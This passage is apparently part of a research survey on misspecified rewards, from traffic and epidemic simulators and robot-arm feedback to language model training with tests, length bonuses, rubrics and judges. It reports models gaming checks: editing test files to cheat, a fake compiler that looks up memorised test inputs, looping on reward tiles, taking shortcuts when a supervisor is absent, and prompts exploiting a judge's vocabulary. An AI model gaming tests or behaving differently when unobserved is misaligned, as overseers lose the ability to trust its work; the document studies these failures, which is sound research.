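| Broader set | −750 | −268 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Known features | −675 | −11,900 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
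| Epidemic: base policy | −12.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occupancy penalty | −12.84 | −5,310,000 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Occupancy penalty, longer discriminator training | −11.06 | −4,460,000 | −1.36 | −1.36 |
| Broader set | −11.01 | −63 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Known features | −9.90 | −682,000 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

The base policy for traffic scored −2,280 in the earlier study, so the totals in the two tables aren't comparable.

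All the traffic agents improved on the base policy's true reward, and the original occupancy penalty did best. In the epidemic task, the occupancy penalty did worse than the base policy, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' own definition. The known-features method did best there. Its agent incurred about 4.0 in political cost but raised the proxy by 6.1, for a net gain. The agents trained against the broader set incurred no political cost. In the insulin task, where the known-features method doesn't apply because each reward has only one feature, the occupancy penalty and the broader set gave almost the same true reward (−49,700 and −48,200, against −79,700 for the base policy).

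The scores in the thousands and millions come from rewards that nobody would hold, which put a huge penalty on situations the base policy hardly ever produces. These scores indicate how far an agent strays from the base policy, and training against the broader set clearly reduced that. But its scores are still negative, which means that each of these agents does worse than the base policy under the method's own criterion. The gains are real, but the method doesn't guarantee them.

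The known-features method earned both positive scores. Its agents would beat the base policy by at least 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the epidemic if the true reward used only the proxy's features, with any weights that fit the correlation.

Those guaranteed gains disappear when the evaluation uses the true reward's features. In traffic the score drops from 0.20 to −0.12, below the −0.06 of the agent trained against the broader set. In the epidemic it drops from 0.65 to −0.17, which is still the best of the four trained agents. The drops seem to come from the two quantities that the agents had never seen, because the worst weights are highest on commute time in traffic (0.91) and on political cost in the epidemic (0.97). Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest using such weights to diagnose a faulty proxy, but the weights can identify a neglected quantity only after someone has added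 it to the list of features.

### Choosing the correlation

Both methods require a value for r, which depends on the unknown true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng trained agents at nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best worst-case score. This rule doesn't use the true reward, which makes it more realistic than the way Laidlaw and colleagues chose λ. They selected 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the epidemic and 0.9 for insulin.

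The rule worked well in these tests. With the broader set, only 8 of the 27 agents earned more true reward than the base policy, and the rule picked one of those eight in each task. But its logic is not entirely sound, because scores at different values of r don't measure the same thing. A higher r usually means a smaller set of possible rewards and therefore a milder worst case.

Agents trained at r = 0.1 did much worse than the base policy in all three tasks, with a true reward of −1,428 in traffic, for example. In theory, a low r is a safe choice because it should keep the agent close to the base policy. As with the large insulin penalty, an exact solution would not have failed in this way, so the problem is probably in the estimates of how far the agent has strayed from that policy.

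A designer who can measure the true reward in some situations could estimate the correlation r directly. With 100 independent measurements and an observed correlation of 0.6, the standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest using the lower end for caution. The measurements must come from the base policy's behaviour, and someone must be able to judge the true reward there. For a quantity like political cost, that means asking people.

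## Finding and repairing the error with human feedback, 2018 to 2026

Besides estimating how well a proxy agrees with the true reward, people can help identify what is wrong with it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) used the pushes people give a robot arm to correct its planned path to tell a wrong weight from a missing feature. If a push would make sense under some weighting of the robot's features, the robot probably has the wrong weights. Otherwise, the person probably cares about something the robot doesn't measure.

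### When no weights explain a push

The robot is an arm with seven joints that carries a cup to a table. It plans the path with the lowest cost, which is a weighted sum of features such as distance from the table. When a person pushes the arm, an ordinary learning rule estimates the path the person wants and changes the weights:

new weights = old weights − α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

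Here α sets the size of the change. Pushing the arm towards the table lowers its total distance from the table, so the penalty on distance rises and the arm stays lower for the rest of the task.

This rule assumes that every push is about a feature in the robot's reward function. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) show how this assumption can fail. A person corrects the arm to keep a coffee mug upright, but the robot reasons only about distance from the table. The corrections also happen to move the arm up or down a little. The rule treats those movements as instructions, so the robot learns an unintended weight and its path starts to oscillate.

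Their remedy is a confidence parameter, β, which measures how well the robot's features explain what the person did. If β is zero, the person might as well be pushing at random as far as those features are concerned. A high β means that the push was an efficient way to change them. Earlier methods fixed β in advance, but here the robot estimates it from each push:

β = k / [2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)]

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of a push, and λ sets how much people mind the effort.

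In an invented example, pushes have two dimensions, λ is 1, and the only feature is distance from the table. Someone who wants the arm lower pushes down with a force of 3 and accidentally pushes sideways with a force of 0.5. A force of 3 straight down would have had the same effect on the feature. The squared magnitudes of the two pushes differ by 0.25, so β is 4. Someone else wants the arm farther from their body, and pushes sideways with a force of 4 and accidentally down with a force of 1. A force of 1 straight down would have had the same effect on the feature. The squared magnitudes differ by 16, so β is about 0.06.

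These values mean little on their own, so the researchers calibrated them. They asked 12 people to correct particular features, and the robot's estimated confidence was significantly higher when it had the relevant feature than when it didn't. From these two sets of estimates, the robot calculates the probability that its features explain a new push, and scales the change in its weights accordingly.

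In the mug example, confidence is low from the start and the weight on distance changes much less. But the robot doesn't learn to keep the mug upright, because it still has no feature for the mug's angle. Bobu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a robot should ideally also identify the missing feature. Their method limits the harm from an ontological error but doesn't correct the error.

They tested it on another 12 people, who corrected the arm in four tasks. In two, the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair. When the feature was missing, the new rule brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the desired path than the ordinary rule did. When the feature was present, the two rules did about equally well. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the new rule, but they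 didn't rate the robot as better at completing or understanding the task, as one would expect if the rule only keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing.

### A missing feature can look like a wrong weight

The 2020 paper also covers full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. The robot had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. It computed the probability of each combination of 19 sets of weights and nine levels of confidence, which ranged from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people gave demonstrations in four situations.

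| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in every set of weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, high confidence that people wanted to avoid the laptop |
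| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

The different starting position matters because some paths that avoided the person's body also kept well away from the laptop. A higher weight on avoiding the laptop could account for those paths, so the robot mistook a missing feature for a wrong weight.

Substitutions such as mean speed for commute time would be prone to the same mistake, because feedback about the real concern will often look like feedback about the stand-in. The demonstrations that distinguished the two came from people who kept the robot away from their own bodies but ignored the laptop. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence was lower than when it had the right feature. On the merge road, the equivalent of those distinguishing demonstrations would be feedback on an agent that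 blocks the ramp.

Confidence can also be low when no feature is missing. The table feature adds up the distance at every moment, so the best path drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the arm gradually. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a poor model of how people behave. They also warn that a richer set of possible rewards is more likely to contain a wrong one that fits a given demonstration. A neural network reward would therefore need a lot of varied feedback before a missing concern showed up as low confidence.

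### Features that demonstrations leave open

Even when a reward model includes the right feature, demonstrations may not reveal its weight. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the cup's distance from a laptop varies between demonstrations. A standard algorithm would therefore give that distance a low weight. This may be correct, or the person may care about the distance but have been unable to attend to everything at once.

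To model this, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own confidence parameter:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁w₁f₁ + β₂w₂f₂ + …)

If β for the laptop is zero, the weight on the laptop disappears from the formula and every value of it fits the demonstrations equally well. (The weight on lava was undetermined in the same way in Inverse Reward Design.)

The robot looks for such features by measuring how much each one varies across demonstrations. In an invented example, the distance from the laptop is 10, 45, 20, 60 and 30 cm in five demonstrations, a variance of 395. What counts as a large variance depends on the feature, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to different combinations of features and record the typical variances. If, in this example, simulated demonstrators who attend to this distance produce variances around 50 and those who ignore it produce variances around 400, the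 real person probably neglected it. The robot calculates a probability for every possible set of neglected features and picks the most likely set.

Irrelevant features vary widely too. The researchers therefore ask a language model which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and the robot ignores the others. It then tells the person something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests more demonstrations. It learns about the named feature mainly from the new demonstrations and about everything else mainly from the old ones.

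The variance signal doesn't always show whether people care about a feature. For example, if the laptop always stood in a far corner during training, its distance would hardly vary whether or not people cared about it.

In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then received up to five more. It recovered the true reward faster by asking about the features it had flagged than by asking about random ones, though the size of the advantage depended on which features were neglected. The test favoured the method because the simulated people followed the same formula that the method assumes.

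Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot named the neglected feature, showed its current behaviour, or only asked for more demonstrations. The scores below give the change in true reward as a fraction of the range across the test paths.

| Before the new demonstrations, the robot | Change in true reward |
|---|---|
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
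| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |

The difference is statistically significant but small, and it depends largely on how the algorithm weighted the demonstrations. In the first condition only, the algorithm relied on the new demonstrations mainly for the neglected feature. The score in that condition fell to −0.017 without this weighting, and the differences between the three conditions were no longer significant when all of them used it. Merker and colleagues argue that the unequal treatment is fair because only a robot that has named a feature can assume that people attended to it. That is reasonable, but it means that most of the gain came from knowing which feature the demonstrations were about, and there is less evidence that the demonstrations themselves were better. The explanations didn't significantly reduce people's workload. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred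 watching the robot's behaviour, and two preferred no guidance. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether it could identify the neglected feature from real people's demonstrations.

### Asking people to choose between two paths

Asking for more demonstrations relies on someone who has already struggled to give them. *Asking Smarter Questions*, by the same three researchers, has the robot show the person two paths and ask which is better. The robot uses the same diagnosis to sort the features into three groups. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the weights on irrelevant ones are close to zero. It then picks the pair of paths it expects to learn the most from asking about. Since it is most uncertain about the neglected features, it tends to pick paths that differ on those.

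In two simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks, this method earned 13.0 per cent more true reward after five questions, and 11.3 per cent more after ten, than the standard method, which starts from everything inferred from the demonstrations. The largest advantage in any single test was 30.8 per cent, after four questions, when the demonstrations reflected neither how close a utensil came to a person nor whether it pointed at them.

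The robot can also tell people to consider only the neglected features when they answer. In simulations with one neglected feature, this improved the robot's performance at first, but performance declined as the robot asked more questions. A person who considers only the laptop can show that a greater distance is better, but not how much more the cup may tilt to gain an extra centimetre. The robot therefore learns about the neglected feature's weight but not how to balance it against the others, and numeric errors arise in that balance. One participant in the user study was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature.

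In that study, 12 people answered ten questions per task. The revised starting beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload. But the researchers told the robot which features were well taught and which were neglected. They note that errors in this sorting would carry over into the robot's beliefs. In simulation, the initial score fell when the robot wrongly flagged a well-taught feature as neglected.

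Both 2026 methods start from a list of candidate features, so they address uncertain weights more directly than missing concepts. The language model only shortens the list. If it removes a feature that matters, the robot will assume that feature's weight is close to zero, so the filter creates an omission. A language model could also propose features, which might add a concern nobody had listed, but the researchers wrote the lists for these experiments.

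### Adding a correction to the proxy

A repair doesn't have to identify the faulty weight or the missing feature. In Preference-Based Reward Repair, a method from Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, the agent trains on

repaired reward = proxy reward + g

where g is a neural network that takes a state, an action and the next state, and outputs a number. At first g is zero. In each round, the agent trains on the current reward, and people compare its runs with those of a base policy. The program then fits g to all the comparisons so far, and the next round begins.

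This can correct either kind of error because g can be any function of its inputs. In the earlier braking example, the proxy's weight on harsh braking was 0.2 when it should have been 1, and subtracting another 0.8 for each harsh braking would fix it. On the merge road, g would have to cancel the reward for speed and add a penalty for commute time. The program looks for a correction that makes the reward agree with the comparisons, and nobody has to identify the error. However, g can't represent a concern that isn't reflected in the states and actions.

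Many different corrections would fit the same comparisons. The program chooses among them by minimising a loss with three parts:

- The first part is large when the repaired reward gives a low probability to the choices people made. That probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the repaired reward of the preferred run minus that of the other.
- The second part applies to pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly. It penalises the square of the correction to each run, so the program leaves the reward alone where it seems to work.
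- The third part applies to pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. It penalises the square of the correction to the preferred run, so the program tends to fix the ranking by lowering the reward of the other run.

It matters which run's reward changes. Suppose blocking the ramp scores 27 under the proxy reward and the base policy's merge scores 20, but people prefer the merge. A smoother merge, which the agent hasn't tried, would score 24.

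| | Original proxy | Merge raised by 8 | Blocking lowered by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the ramp | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Merge like the base policy | 20 | 28 | 20 |
| Merge more smoothly | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Agent's next policy | Block | Copy the base policy | Merge more smoothly |

Both corrections are consistent with the comparison, but raising the score for merging teaches the agent to copy the base policy, while lowering the score for blocking leaves it free to try something better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw the agent copy the base policy in a grid world when they removed the second and third parts of the loss. It overvalued whatever the base policy did and stopped exploring.

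The third part suits proxies that reward something too much, which the researchers think is the most common fault. Other proxies reward something too little, so the program reduces the second and third parts as it collects more pairs that the proxy ranked correctly. The method can also stop too soon, because once the agent beats the base policy and the proxy ranks the two correctly, the comparisons are unlikely to lead to further changes, even if a better policy exists.

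### Results in four simulators

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on three tasks from the 2022 study and on the tomato-watering grid world mentioned earlier. The baselines included learning a reward from comparisons alone, fitting a correction without the extra loss terms, and training on the original proxy with an occupancy penalty.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Comparisons per round | Significantly better than every rival in at least one round? |
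|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Political cost is missing | 6,241 | Yes |
| Insulin | Financial cost replaces health risk | 1,521 | Yes |
| Tomato grid world | Standing at the sprinkler earns reward | 361 | Yes |
| Traffic merge | Mean velocity replaces commute time | 361 | No |

The agents eventually beat the base policy in all four tasks, and no other method did significantly better once the comparisons had begun. In the traffic task, after two rounds, the method did no better than learning a reward from comparisons alone, so the hand-written proxy gave it little or no early advantage.

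The grid world shows what can go wrong without a proxy or a base policy. One agent learned its reward only from comparisons. Runs with more tomatoes always won, so the agent learned a reward for simply standing on a tomato square. After 1,800 comparisons it was going in circles at a single tomato, much like the agent that stayed on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge. Another competing method started from the proxy but compared only its own runs. Its agent kept heading for the sprinkler, so it learned only about the few tomatoes on the way.

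The four proxies in the table have a wrong or missing quantity, or reward something worthless. The researchers also tested a purely numeric error, using an epidemic reward that was correct except that its penalty for critical cases was a twentieth of the right size. In the earlier invented outbreak, that error would be just enough to make doing nothing look better than restrictions. The method repaired this reward too, with fewer comparisons than learning one from scratch. It also needed only one round to repair a traffic reward that had no term for vehicle speed. These tests support the claim that one procedure can handle both ontological and numeric errors.

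The quality of the base policy hardly mattered. A randomly initialised policy worked about as well, apparently because the comparisons depend more on contrast than on a good example. The proxy did have to contain some information about the task. When the researchers replaced it with a random neural network in the grid world, the method failed to recover good behaviour.

In these experiments, a program rather than people compared whole runs by their true reward, with some random error, because asking experts would have cost too much. In the epidemic task, two rounds of feedback required 12,482 comparisons of simulated outbreaks, each 192 steps long. Real people might also make more mistakes than the program. When the researchers doubled the noise in the grid world, so that a pair the program had judged correctly 90 per cent of the time was judged correctly only 75 per cent of the time, performance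 fell. The researchers prove that once the agent's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the base policy, but the proof assumes that every pair of runs is judged without error.

A repaired reward may also fail under further training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new agents on the final rewards for longer than during the repair. In the traffic and epidemic tasks, the agents did as well or better. In the insulin task, they did well at first, but with much more training the patient's health got worse. The comparisons had covered only agents trained for a limited time, and the longer training presumably led to policies that nobody had compared. The researchers advise training the final agent for the same number of steps as the agents used in the repair.

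## The two errors in language model training, 2025 and 2026

In the simulators, researchers could write the proxy and the true reward as short formulas. Language models learn from three main kinds of reward, not all of which have a formula to inspect. A rubric lists criteria for answering a particular question, and a second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets. An automatic checker runs the model's code or compares its final answer with a known one. A reward model is a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score answers.

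*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the rubric reward as a weighted sum of criterion scores, so the criteria are the features. Developers also add up separate rewards for correctness, format and length, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes. The distinction between a wrong weight and a wrong quantity applies directly to these sums. However, the experimenters mostly describe faults in rewards in other terms, so applying the 2022 labels to their work is an interpretation.

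Most of the experiments use the training algorithm group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, to the same question. The program scores each answer, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

### Tests in place of correct code

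Programmers want code that works on every input, but they can test only some inputs. To measure the effect of this limit, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained the same small model in two ways on 250 short Python tasks. In one version, a program earned the reward by passing the task's original tests, about three in all. In the other, it had to pass a different set of about 105. The random seeds and amount of training were the same in both.

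The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that passed these tests but failed the larger set, and found that about 48 per cent were actually wrong. Yet on new tasks, the model trained on the larger set was ahead of the one trained on the original tests by only 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75.

The harm was small, probably because training didn't teach the model to look for gaps in the tests. Wrong programs made up about the same share of rewarded answers throughout training, and the model was already writing them before it began. Zhang limits the result to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps.

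This error is ontological if the reward measures passing the tests instead of correctness. One could also call it an error of scope, because the tests check correctness on too few inputs.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows a clearer substitution of a proxy reward for the true one. The researchers gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, and let them edit both. The proxy reward was for passing the test, and the true reward was for correct arithmetic. Only two of the eight models learned to cheat. The researchers then added a step before reinforcement learning, in which they showed the models 15,599 worked examples, about 1.2 per cent of which contained cheating. After this, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had previously solved the puzzles honestly, cheated on 96 per cent of them, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated. The reward had the same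 fault in every run, so the differences came from what each model had learned beforehand.

Large programs leave more room for code to pass its tests without being correct. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 projects, from a small data parser to an operating system. The tests visible to the agents checked features one at a time, such as two database commands run separately, and the hidden tests combined them. The study involved no reinforcement learning, but the agents kept revising their code to pass the visible tests and nearly always succeeded. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs.

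More capable models had smaller gaps, the opposite of the 2022 result for larger networks. This may be because the gap also measures ordinary incompetence. A programmer who gets each feature working but can't combine them will pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones without exploiting anything. Zhao and colleagues count both this kind of failure and actual exploitation as reward hacking.

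### The weight on length

The best experiment for a numeric error varies a weight and keeps the reward terms fixed. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and two rewards for mathematics. The model received 1 for a correct answer and w, the weight being varied, for keeping its response within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

With w = 1, the share of responses over the limit on AIME, a hard competition, fell from 85.6 to 2.1 per cent. Accuracy fell from 55.4 to 50.2 per cent, although it rose slightly on four easier sets of problems. Lowering w to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by less than half a percentage point. The share clearly increased only at 0.25.

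A short calculation suggests why. Suppose a short response to some problem is correct with probability p and a long one with probability q. The short response earns p + w on average and the long one earns q, so thinking for longer pays only if

q − p > w

With w = 0.5, the extra length must raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Few problems meet this condition, so lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 changes little. As in the braking example, there is a switching point, but here its value differs for each problem. Liu and colleagues explain the result by arguing that brevity is easier to learn than correctness, so a model can learn it much faster.

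Their remedy was to give the length bonus only to correct answers. The short response's reward is then p(1 + w). If p is 0.1, q is 0.4 and w is 1, this change lowers the short response's reward from 1.1 to 0.2, below the long response's 0.4.

| Training on AIME-style mathematics | AIME accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, bonus for any short response | 50.2% | 2.1% |
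| GRPO, bonus only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, bonus for any short response | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, bonus only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO, the researchers' own algorithm, standardises each reward separately before adding them. Changing the rewarded feature from "short" to "short and correct", as the conditional bonus does, also improved accuracy more than reducing the weight did, even though the problem had looked like a wrong weight.

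GRPO adds a complication that the simulators didn't have, because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel a reward's weight. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong, and the two short ones earn a brevity reward of w while the others earn 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both w/2, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1, +1, −1 and −1 for any positive w. A weight of 0.01 therefore pushes the model towards brevity as strongly as a weight of 1. A training program can avoid this by discarding groups in which every answer is wrong.

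This may explain a failure in *OrderGrad* (2026), where the baseline reward was 1 for a correct answer minus a length penalty of at most 0.2. Under GRPO, the penalty led to poor results and the model's outputs collapsed, even though any correct answer scored higher than any wrong one, which seems a sensible priority.

Other changes to reward weights have little effect. *RUBAS* (2026), on training safer agents, found that safety scores differed by only 0.1 to 3.0 points between weights that a judge chose for each task and one fixed set. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) reports that results differed by at most 1.3 per cent when the ratio of two reward weights changed from 5:3 to 3:5. Both changes to the weights are modest, and the reward terms may largely favour the same answers.

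### Rubrics that reward saying more

Rubrics can have both errors at once. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a strong judge. Three stronger models compared its answers with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

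About 90 per cent of the rubric weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9 per cent to being correct or leaving something out. That could be a numeric error, with too little weight on the items about what to avoid. It could also be an ontological error, since nobody can list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. Mahmoud and colleagues had only correlational evidence, and suggested changing the weights or adding items as the next experiments.

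Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried both on the same collection of medical rubrics. They also built a new reward that measures precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are necessary and factually correct. They combined precision with the rubric score through a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low.

| Reward | Preferred to the untrained model | Length relative to the untrained model |
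|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 3.1% | 3.8 times |
| More weight on existing items about what to avoid | 8.5% | 3.7 times |
| Two new items: "necessary" and "factually correct" | 4.3% | 3.5 times |
| Precision, with a judge deciding directly which sentences are necessary | 44.0% | 1.8 times |
| Precision, with necessity worked out from the rubric items | 68.0% | 1.5 times |

Neither simple repair worked. Ryu and colleagues report only one set of heavier weights, chosen by a language model, so a larger increase might have had more effect. The failure of the two new items is more surprising, because they cover the same concerns as the precision reward.

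Part of the reason may be that the two items carry little weight. Mahmoud and colleagues counted about 26 items per question in these rubrics, so two more of average weight would make up only about 7 per cent of the reward. The items are also all-or-nothing. An answer with one false claim fails "factually correct" just as an answer with ten does, so removing nine of the ten does not raise the score on that item. The precision reward gives credit for each correction. Repairing an ontological error therefore requires both naming the missing concern and measuring it in a way that responds to small improvements.

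The size of the final gain should be treated with some caution, because the model that chose between the answers also used conciseness and correctness as criteria, and the precision reward targets both directly. The original rubric did less damage on science questions, where the preference rate rose from 38.6 to 61.5 per cent.

### Old gridworlds in text

The rubric studies use other language models to estimate the true reward. The AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small tasks from 2017, allow an exact comparison because some have both a reward the agent can see and a hidden one that only the researchers can see. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts all nine tasks to text.

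Two of the tasks illustrate different faults, though Çağatan and Zhao don't classify them this way. Boat Race has an ontological error, because the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden reward measures progress around the track. The fault in Absent Supervisor is closer to an error of scope, because taking a short cut carries a penalty that the visible reward includes only when a supervisor is present.

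The researchers first tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B without training them or telling them the goal. In Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini had a visible score of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4. In Boat Race, it stepped back and forth over one arrow, while the "Thinking" version of Qwen3 completed laps. Some of these failures happened because the models didn't know the task. When the researchers told the other Qwen3 version to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0.

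They then trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. Before training, the models did badly and showed no such gap between the two rewards. Afterwards, every size had learned to loop in Boat Race, and the 7- and 14-billion models scored about 22 on the visible reward and about 0 on the hidden one. In Absent Supervisor, the smaller two had hidden scores near zero. The 14-billion model reached about 40 visible and 25 hidden, so training improved its real performance while opening a gap. (Its runs on these two tasks ended before the scores had settled.)

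Çağatan and Zhao tried four remedies, not all of them on every task:

- giving credit for individual steps as well as whole runs
- a prompt that encouraged exploration
- a record of the last ten steps instead of two
- a bonus for less predictable choices

None of these changes closed the gap. The exploration prompt only delayed the model's use of the shortcut, and a larger bonus for unpredictability made the model incoherent. The researchers conclude that a competent model finds a rewarding strategy at once and never tries the safe one.

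The scores suggest another explanation for the looping in Boat Race. The untrained model that completed laps had a visible score of 24, against about 22 for the trained models that looped, so the reward would have favored laps only slightly even if a model had tried both. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut carries no penalty when the supervisor is absent. All four remedies changed how the model searched and left the reward unchanged.

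### One flaw, three ways to optimise

Developers can also optimise a score without changing the model's weights. They can generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, or revise the instructions in the prompt until scores improve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these methods with training the weights, using five possible outputs and two flawed scorers.

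| Output | Initial probability | True reward | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Scorer A overrates two rare outputs, and scorer B overrates the most common one. The average true reward starts at 0.31. With scorer A, keeping the best of ten answers raises it to 0.67, because c usually wins. With a hundred answers, d or e almost always appears, and the average falls to 0.29. A flexible reshaping of the probabilities, Wahi's stand-in for weight training, raises the average to a peak of 0.67 before it falls to 0.40. The stand-in for prompt optimisation can shift the probabilities only in a limited way, and the average ends at 0.60.

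With scorer B, the limit gives no protection. Selection and the stand-in for weight training both do harm from the start, and the restricted prompt method ends at 0.04 because the flawed output was already common. Wahi computed these figures exactly and ran no language model, so the figures don't establish how the methods would rank in practice. In one production system, however, a revised prompt did exploit a judge by adopting its preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, while its precision at identifying defects didn't change.

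The table doesn't show why scorer A gives e a perfect score. The scorer might omit a requirement or give it too little weight, and Wahi's definition of proxy error covers both.

### Rewards without a list of features

The same uncertainty applies to every reward model, because it turns an answer into a single number without listing the qualities behind it. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, optimisation exploits traits such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting because they consistently accompanied answers people approved of. If a reward model gives the higher score to a polished answer with a false claim, it may have detected the falsehood but given it too little weight, or it may not have detected the falsehood at all.

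One way to find out is to edit an answer and see how its score changes. The numbers here are invented.

| Edit | Change in true reward | Reward model with a wrong weight | Reward model with a missing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 100 words without adding information | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Correct a false claim, keeping the length the same | +1 | +0.2 | 0 |

Both reward models favour padding, and only the second edit distinguishes them.

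In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) ran a similar test on judges. A rubric lists its criteria, but the judge that applies them is also a neural network, so the same question arises within each criterion. In one of their examples, the rubric requires the model to ask where a patient lives, but the judge gives credit to an answer that merely says guidelines differ by region. Fan and Yoon point out that changing a criterion's weight cannot fix wording loose enough to let such an answer pass.

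In one test, another model took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content that the criterion required. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0 per cent of them and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8 per cent. When the deletion removed only generic statements, the figures were 93.1 and 95.0 per cent. A judge that couldn't detect the required content at all should give credit about equally often after either deletion. Both judges withdrew credit more often when the required content was gone, but still far too rarely. They may have given that content too little weight on every criterion, or missed it entirely on some criteria and judged others accurately.

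Editing answers is a limited way to diagnose which error a reward model contains. The model may penalise a false date in a history answer but not a false dose in a medical one, so accuracy can look underweighted in the first case and absent in the second. The person making the edits also has to think of the right qualities to vary. Penalising departures from a base policy, which Laidlaw and colleagues also tried on a language model, doesn't require knowing which error the reward contains.
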